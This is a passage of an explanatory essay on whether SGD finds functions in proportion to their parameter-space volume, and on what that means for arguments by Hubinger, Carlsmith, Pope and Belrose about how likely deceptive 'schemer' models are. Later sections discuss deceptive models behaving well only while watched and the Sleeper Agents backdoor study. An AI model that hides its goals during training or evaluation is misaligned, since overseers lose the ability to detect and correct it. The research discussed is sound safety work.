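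Peleg and Hein never used guess and check with more than 32 training images or more than two classes, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially. A random function has a one in four billion chance of fitting 32 binary labels. Their result is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis as a general rule, but weaker evidence about large training sets. The 2020 comparison found a much closer match with 20,000 images than with 1,000, and many very different functions can fit a small number of images. An advantage of their method is that it samples ordinary finite networks directly, without using a Gaussian process to approximate them.

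Proofs can cover networks that are infeasible to sample. In *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of weight matrices and the task is to recover an unknown matrix from limited measurements. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The intuition for width is that when the inner dimensions are very large, the entries of a random product become nearly independent, so knowing some of them reveals little about the others. For depth, the intuition is that a product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single pattern, which helps if the unknown matrix is also simple.

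In matrix factorisation, the result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed, and the result for width is worse than the flat line they found. The theorem shows that gradient descent can be necessary in a wide model. But matrix factorisation is much simpler than image or language modelling, and because width and depth have opposite effects, the theorem doesn't predict what happens in a network that is both wide and deep.

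### Measuring volumes

Another approach is to estimate the volume around a network that SGD has already found, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did in *Estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network at random*. They moved in random directions from the trained parameters, measured how far they could go before the network's behaviour changed noticeably, and used these distances to estimate how likely randomly drawn parameters would be to land in that neighbourhood. Networks that had overfitted had smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised.

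This method works on language models, for which guess and check is far from feasible. But a function may occupy many separate regions of parameter space, and the method measures only one of them. It also doesn't measure how often SGD ends up in each region. The finding therefore supports a link between volume and generalisation but doesn't test whether P_SGD equals P_B. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict Bayesian claim is likely false.

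Other researchers have borrowed techniques from statistical physics, where "entropy" means the logarithm of a volume. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) measured how much of a small network's parameter space corresponds to each combination of training and test performance on the task of separating points on spirals. Among parameter settings that fit the training data, those with very high test accuracy took up the largest volume, and more so in deeper networks.

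*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several classification and regression tasks, treating the parameters as the positions of moving particles in a physical simulation. At low training loss, the states with the largest volume generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. This is the strongest result in favour of the volume hypothesis, since it doesn't rely on infinite width. However, according to the 2026 journal version, the advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks, and in one task it faded by a width of 1,000. The MNIST network had only 362 parameters, so it is doubtful that the advantage carries over to large networks.

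In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes. Their smallest network had 75,958 parameters, each either −1 or 1, so volume is the number of parameter settings.

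Even so, 2^75,958 settings are far too many to check. Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that changes a few parameters at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and is more likely to move to combinations estimated to be rare. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes a return less likely. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative volumes. The researchers then found the test accuracy with the largest volume among networks with no training errors, since random sampling would almost always land near it.

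They obtained these test accuracies for the base model on MNIST. "Gradient descent" here means training on all the images at every step, while SGD used small batches.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Its lead, in points | SGD | Its lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% | 6.7 |

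Gradient descent's lead fell by more than half. It also shrank as the number of images grew from 30 to 600 for a wider network, for a deeper one, and on pictures of clothing, though not always steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow.

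Measuring the gap in percentage points makes this conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is, because any lead tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, but SGD's accuracy varied by several points from run to run. Random sampling improves greatly with more data, but whether it is catching up depends on the measure and on the training method.

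The amount of data also doesn't fully explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues found their advantage on MNIST with only 250 training images, while Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent well ahead with 300. Network size may be part of the reason, since Yang and colleagues used such a small network. But in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider network did better than the base model under random sampling too, so width doesn't fully explain the disagreement either.

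Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects rather than model large-scale training. Their slowest run took 645 hours for 600 images, and ordinary networks have continuous weights. The 2020 comparison found no lead for SGD at 10,000 images. That would fit a continuing decline in SGD's lead, but the comparison relied on a Gaussian process and an easier, two-class task.

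## Arguments about inner alignment that rest on inductive bias

Skalse's post leaves open whether a simplicity bias makes unintended goals more or less likely, but its claim about volumes implies a way to work this out. Let A be the function that an aligned model computes and D the function that a deceptive model computes, and suppose that both fit the training set S perfectly. Dividing one Bayesian posterior by the other gives

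P_B(D|S) / P_B(A|S) = [P(D) / P(S)] / [P(A) / P(S)] = P(D) / P(A)

P(S) cancels, so the odds equal the ratio of the two functions' prior volumes. More training data won't change the odds if both functions also fit the new examples. If SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, the same odds hold for trained networks, whatever path training took. The odds of getting any deceptive model rather than any aligned one are the ratio of the two groups' total volumes.

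On MNIST, SGD matched random sampling only to within about a factor of ten, so the odds between two functions could be wrong by a factor of up to 100. The ratio of their volumes would therefore still show which one SGD is more likely to find if it were a million to one, but not if it were five to one.

A more serious problem is that the experiments distinguished functions only by their labels for test images that resembled the training images. A deceptive model behaves well whenever it can't tell a situation from training, so it could match an aligned model on every test of this kind. The experiments would then count the two as one function and measure only their combined volume.

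The unit with 27 settings shows how this could mislead. Suppose the training examples are again (0,0) → 0 and (1,1) → 0, the only test input is (0,1), and (1,0) first appears after deployment. Fourteen settings fit the training data, and 13 of them output 0 on the test. Of those 13, 12 compute "always 0" and one computes "1 only for (1,0)". A training method could reach one of the 13 exactly as often as random sampling does, and the comparison would then show perfect agreement even if the method picked the "1 only for (1,0)" setting every time.

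Nobody has measured the ratio for models that have goals, so the debate has relied on arguments about which kind of model is simpler or more common.

### Does the path matter?

Evan Hubinger gave the best-known of these arguments in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* As in the mazes where every door is red, you can't tell from a model's behaviour in training which goal it has learned, so Hubinger uses inductive bias to judge which goal is more likely.

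Hubinger considers whether training has high path dependence, where similar runs can end at very different models depending on what happens along the way, or low path dependence, where they converge on essentially the same simple solution. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites repeated fine-tuning (further training) of the language model BERT on the same data, which produced models that sometimes generalised alike and sometimes very differently. The evidence for low path dependence is Mingard's results and "grokking", where a network trained on arithmetic makes no progress for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

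The talk says Mingard's experiments compared the probabilities of particular final weights, but they compared the probabilities of functions. They also support a weaker claim than convergence on one solution. If two functions have equal volumes, random sampling finds each equally often, and SGD would also give different results from run to run if it matched random sampling. The BERT result is therefore compatible with the Bayesian claim. Refuting that claim would require showing that training reaches some functions much more or less often than their volumes predict.

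If the path does matter, the volume ratio no longer gives the odds, but Hubinger still expects deception. A model first picks up rough goals that correlate with reward, and perfecting them takes many small steps with shrinking returns. But once the model understands how it is being trained, making its existing goals long-term improves its performance at once, because it then has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

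For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Any model that does well in a demanding environment needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. An aligned model has to encode what its makers want, or at least a reliable way of finding it out, while a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. The deceptive model's advantage in simplicity grows as the makers' wishes get more complicated.

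A bias towards fast computation would favour the aligned model, because the deceptive one has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its own goal. Hubinger doubts that developers will want such a bias. In an experiment on translation, models just large enough to fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data, which Hubinger reads as a sign that favouring speed hurts generalisation. But the experiment varied the models' size, and having few parameters is also a kind of simplicity, so it doesn't cleanly separate a bias towards speed from a bias towards simplicity.

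A listener objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, since it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that the deceptive model can use its general knowledge of the world to work out what training rewards. It can hold the answer in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, rather than in its weights, which are fixed after training. This takes extra computation but, on Hubinger's account, no extra description in the weights.

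### How much simplicity is at stake

Hubinger measures the problem in "bits underwater", where each bit doubles the odds in favour of deception. Ten bits, or odds of about 1,000 to one, might be manageable, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how people train models. Hubinger doesn't estimate the number in the talk.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the advantage in the section *Simplicity arguments* of a 2023 report on deceptive models, which Carlsmith calls schemers. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters an algorithm uses. The section cites Mingard's work as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions, though Carlsmith had not examined that work in depth.

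If a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept uses at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity. But it would save less than this, because it also needs the concept of honesty to behave well in training. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

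Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, any one of which a 50-bit label can pick out. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the simplest possible goal over an average one saves at most 50 parameters, a twenty-billionth of the model's total. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

Whether 50 parameters is too few to matter depends on why SGD favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which increases reward. Freeing 50 out of a trillion would then make almost no difference. But if the preference comes from volume, every extra bit that has to take a particular value halves the volume. Saving 50 bits would then give odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to one, in the schemer's favour. The argument would also be very sensitive to any additional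 bits the schemer needs. If its extra reasoning fixed 60 bits, the odds would be about 1,000 to one against it. The coding bound can't determine the odds, because an upper limit on each volume doesn't determine their ratio.

Carlsmith also points out that if SGD strongly favoured simple goals and the path training took didn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if it was trained to collect gold coins. He is sceptical of this odd prediction. Such strong selection would also weaken the motive for deception, since training would keep simplifying the goal that the deception was meant to protect.

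Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in reply to Carlsmith's report that counting parameters favours the aligned model. An image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw the picture the user asked for. Nobody expects generators to work like this, even though there are many possible llamas and only one direct route. Drawing and erasing a llama requires particular parameter values, while a network that skips these steps can leave the same parameters almost random. In Pope's view, having a private goal and reasoning from it to good behaviour also adds extra steps, which similarly reduce the volume of parameter space that deceptive models occupy.

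Hubinger replied that the comparison leaves out the hard part, which is working out what training rewards. A model without a long-term goal may have to store that information, while a deceptive model can derive it. So the disagreement is over whether storing or deriving it fixes more parameters. A longer derivation needs more units in a network that can't reuse the same ones repeatedly, which supports Pope, but how many more is unknown for any network with goals.

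### Counting goals, functions and parameters

Some arguments that models will be deceptive rely more on the number of possible goals than on their simplicity. In these arguments, training will probably produce a schemer because very many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and only a few are what its makers intended. Hubinger's talk includes an informal version. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a similar argument, in which only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival.

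In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. As with CIFAR-10, almost all the functions that fit the training data do badly on new data, yet the network generalised. Networks can also represent functions that do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained one by rewarding a classifier for errors on held-out data. It had near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same task reached 98.5%.

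Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided up. They also doubt that networks contain a separate goal that could be swapped for another, and see talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

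They argue in part that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. This is evidence against scheming, but probably not strong evidence, because training can evidently overcome this bias when the task requires it. For example, a language model already has to change its answer completely when a user adds the word "not".

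Hubinger replied in the comments that the addition example fails because it counts functions instead of programs or parameter settings. A commenter imagined a network with one megabyte of memory, or eight million bits. If memorising the training data takes half of it, the other four million bits can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 networks memorise the data. A simple rule that takes 8,000 bits leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so by this count vastly more networks implement the rule, and one should expect generalisation.

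The parameter-function map supports this reply, because functions that fit the same data can have very different volumes. But it also undermines the argument that schemers are likely because many goals lead to scheming, since the volume of each function matters as well as the number of goals. If a million deceptive functions each have a billionth of the volume of one aligned function, together they have a thousandth of its volume. One commenter noted that Hubinger, in his talk, had counted essentially one model that shares its makers' exact goals, although a great many parameter settings would implement it. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation and that he had always meant to count parameter settings.

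Belrose wasn't satisfied, because training searches through the parameters of a network of fixed size, not through programs of different lengths. Belrose challenged Hubinger to make the argument with a Gaussian process, the approximation that Mingard and colleagues used. Hubinger agreed that this was exactly the right kind of argument but said it is very hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. So both sides accept that counting functions is a mistake, but neither has a count over parameters.

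Another commenter defended Belrose and Pope's broader point with an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2023. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange strategies would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. This is good evidence that the goal a network learns isn't a random pick from those that fit. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a deceptive agent would also have collected the coin wherever it lay, so moving the coin rules out "run right" without changing the ratio of deceptive to aligned volumes.

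### From classifiers to language models

Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is unlikely in a language model that has only learned to predict text, and he worries more about later training. That later training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. We can learn little about either stage from the 2020 experiments.

A classifier can reach zero training error, but a text often has several plausible next words, so no model predicts it perfectly. The likelihood P(S|f) is then no longer just 0 or 1, and the odds become

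P_B(D|S) / P_B(A|S) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(S|D) / P(S|A)]

The prior ratio alone determines which model is more probable only if both predict the data equally well. Even tiny differences in prediction add up. If the deceptive model's predictions are worse by an average of 0.001 bits per word, then after a million words the data favour the aligned model by 1,000 bits, which would outweigh a 50-bit advantage in simplicity. If the deceptive model's predictions are better by the same amount, the effect is just as large in its favour. This assumes that SGD weighs likelihoods as Bayes' rule does, which the comparisons on classifiers with no training errors couldn't test.

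Fine-tuning also starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so the volumes of functions under random parameters are no longer the relevant prior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied a case where this matters. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, although nothing in the examples obviously requires this. They repeated one such fine-tuning with different learning schedules, looking for a solution that fitted the examples equally well but did less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use the original models' activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

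This is some evidence for low path dependence within fine-tuning, with the earlier training acting as the prior. But there might be a gentler solution that the schedules didn't reach, and Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour, not volumes. The bad behaviour was also visible in the evaluations, where a deceptive model would try to hide it.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested how strongly language models generalise from new facts. The researchers added the same data about an invented system of categories to the training of models from two families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion to 7 billion), and measured generalisation over the last 1,000 steps of this training. With a few exceptions, models that had already learned more about language in general generalised more strongly, while larger models generalised less. Hubinger had suggested in the 2024 exchange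 that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, since they generalise better. The larger models in this experiment did not generalise better, at least with the amount of new data held fixed.

The training data also affect which solution a network learns. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that could either look up earlier items by their content or rely on their position. Only looking up by content works on new kinds of input. The transformer learned that method when the training data were varied and relied on position when they were uniform, with a sharp transition between the two. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that the optimiser can also change what kind of solution a network learns, and that most measures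 of complexity are too coarse to tell one architecture from another. An argument that a deceptive model is simpler by 50 bits would require a much finer measure.

Reinforcement learning takes training even further from the setting of the 2020 experiments, because the model's own outputs become its training data. Two runs that differ early on may go on to learn from different examples, so there isn't a single fixed S. Belrose and Pope point out that one common form of reinforcement learning is still equivalent to Bayesian inference. It penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and the ideal result gives each output y a probability proportional to

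p0(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p0 is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. But this is a posterior over outputs, not over functions or parameters. A deceptive and an aligned model that give the same outputs throughout training satisfy it equally well.

Hubinger's preferred evidence in the 2024 exchange was *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and others deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them ordinary safety training. The deception disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. A critic objected that deception trained in on purpose may be harder or easier to remove than deception that arises by itself, and that the experiments don't show whether deception would arise by itself. The experiments do bear on path dependence. If the starting point made no difference, these models should have ended up the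 same after safety training as models that had never learned to deceive, and the large ones did not.
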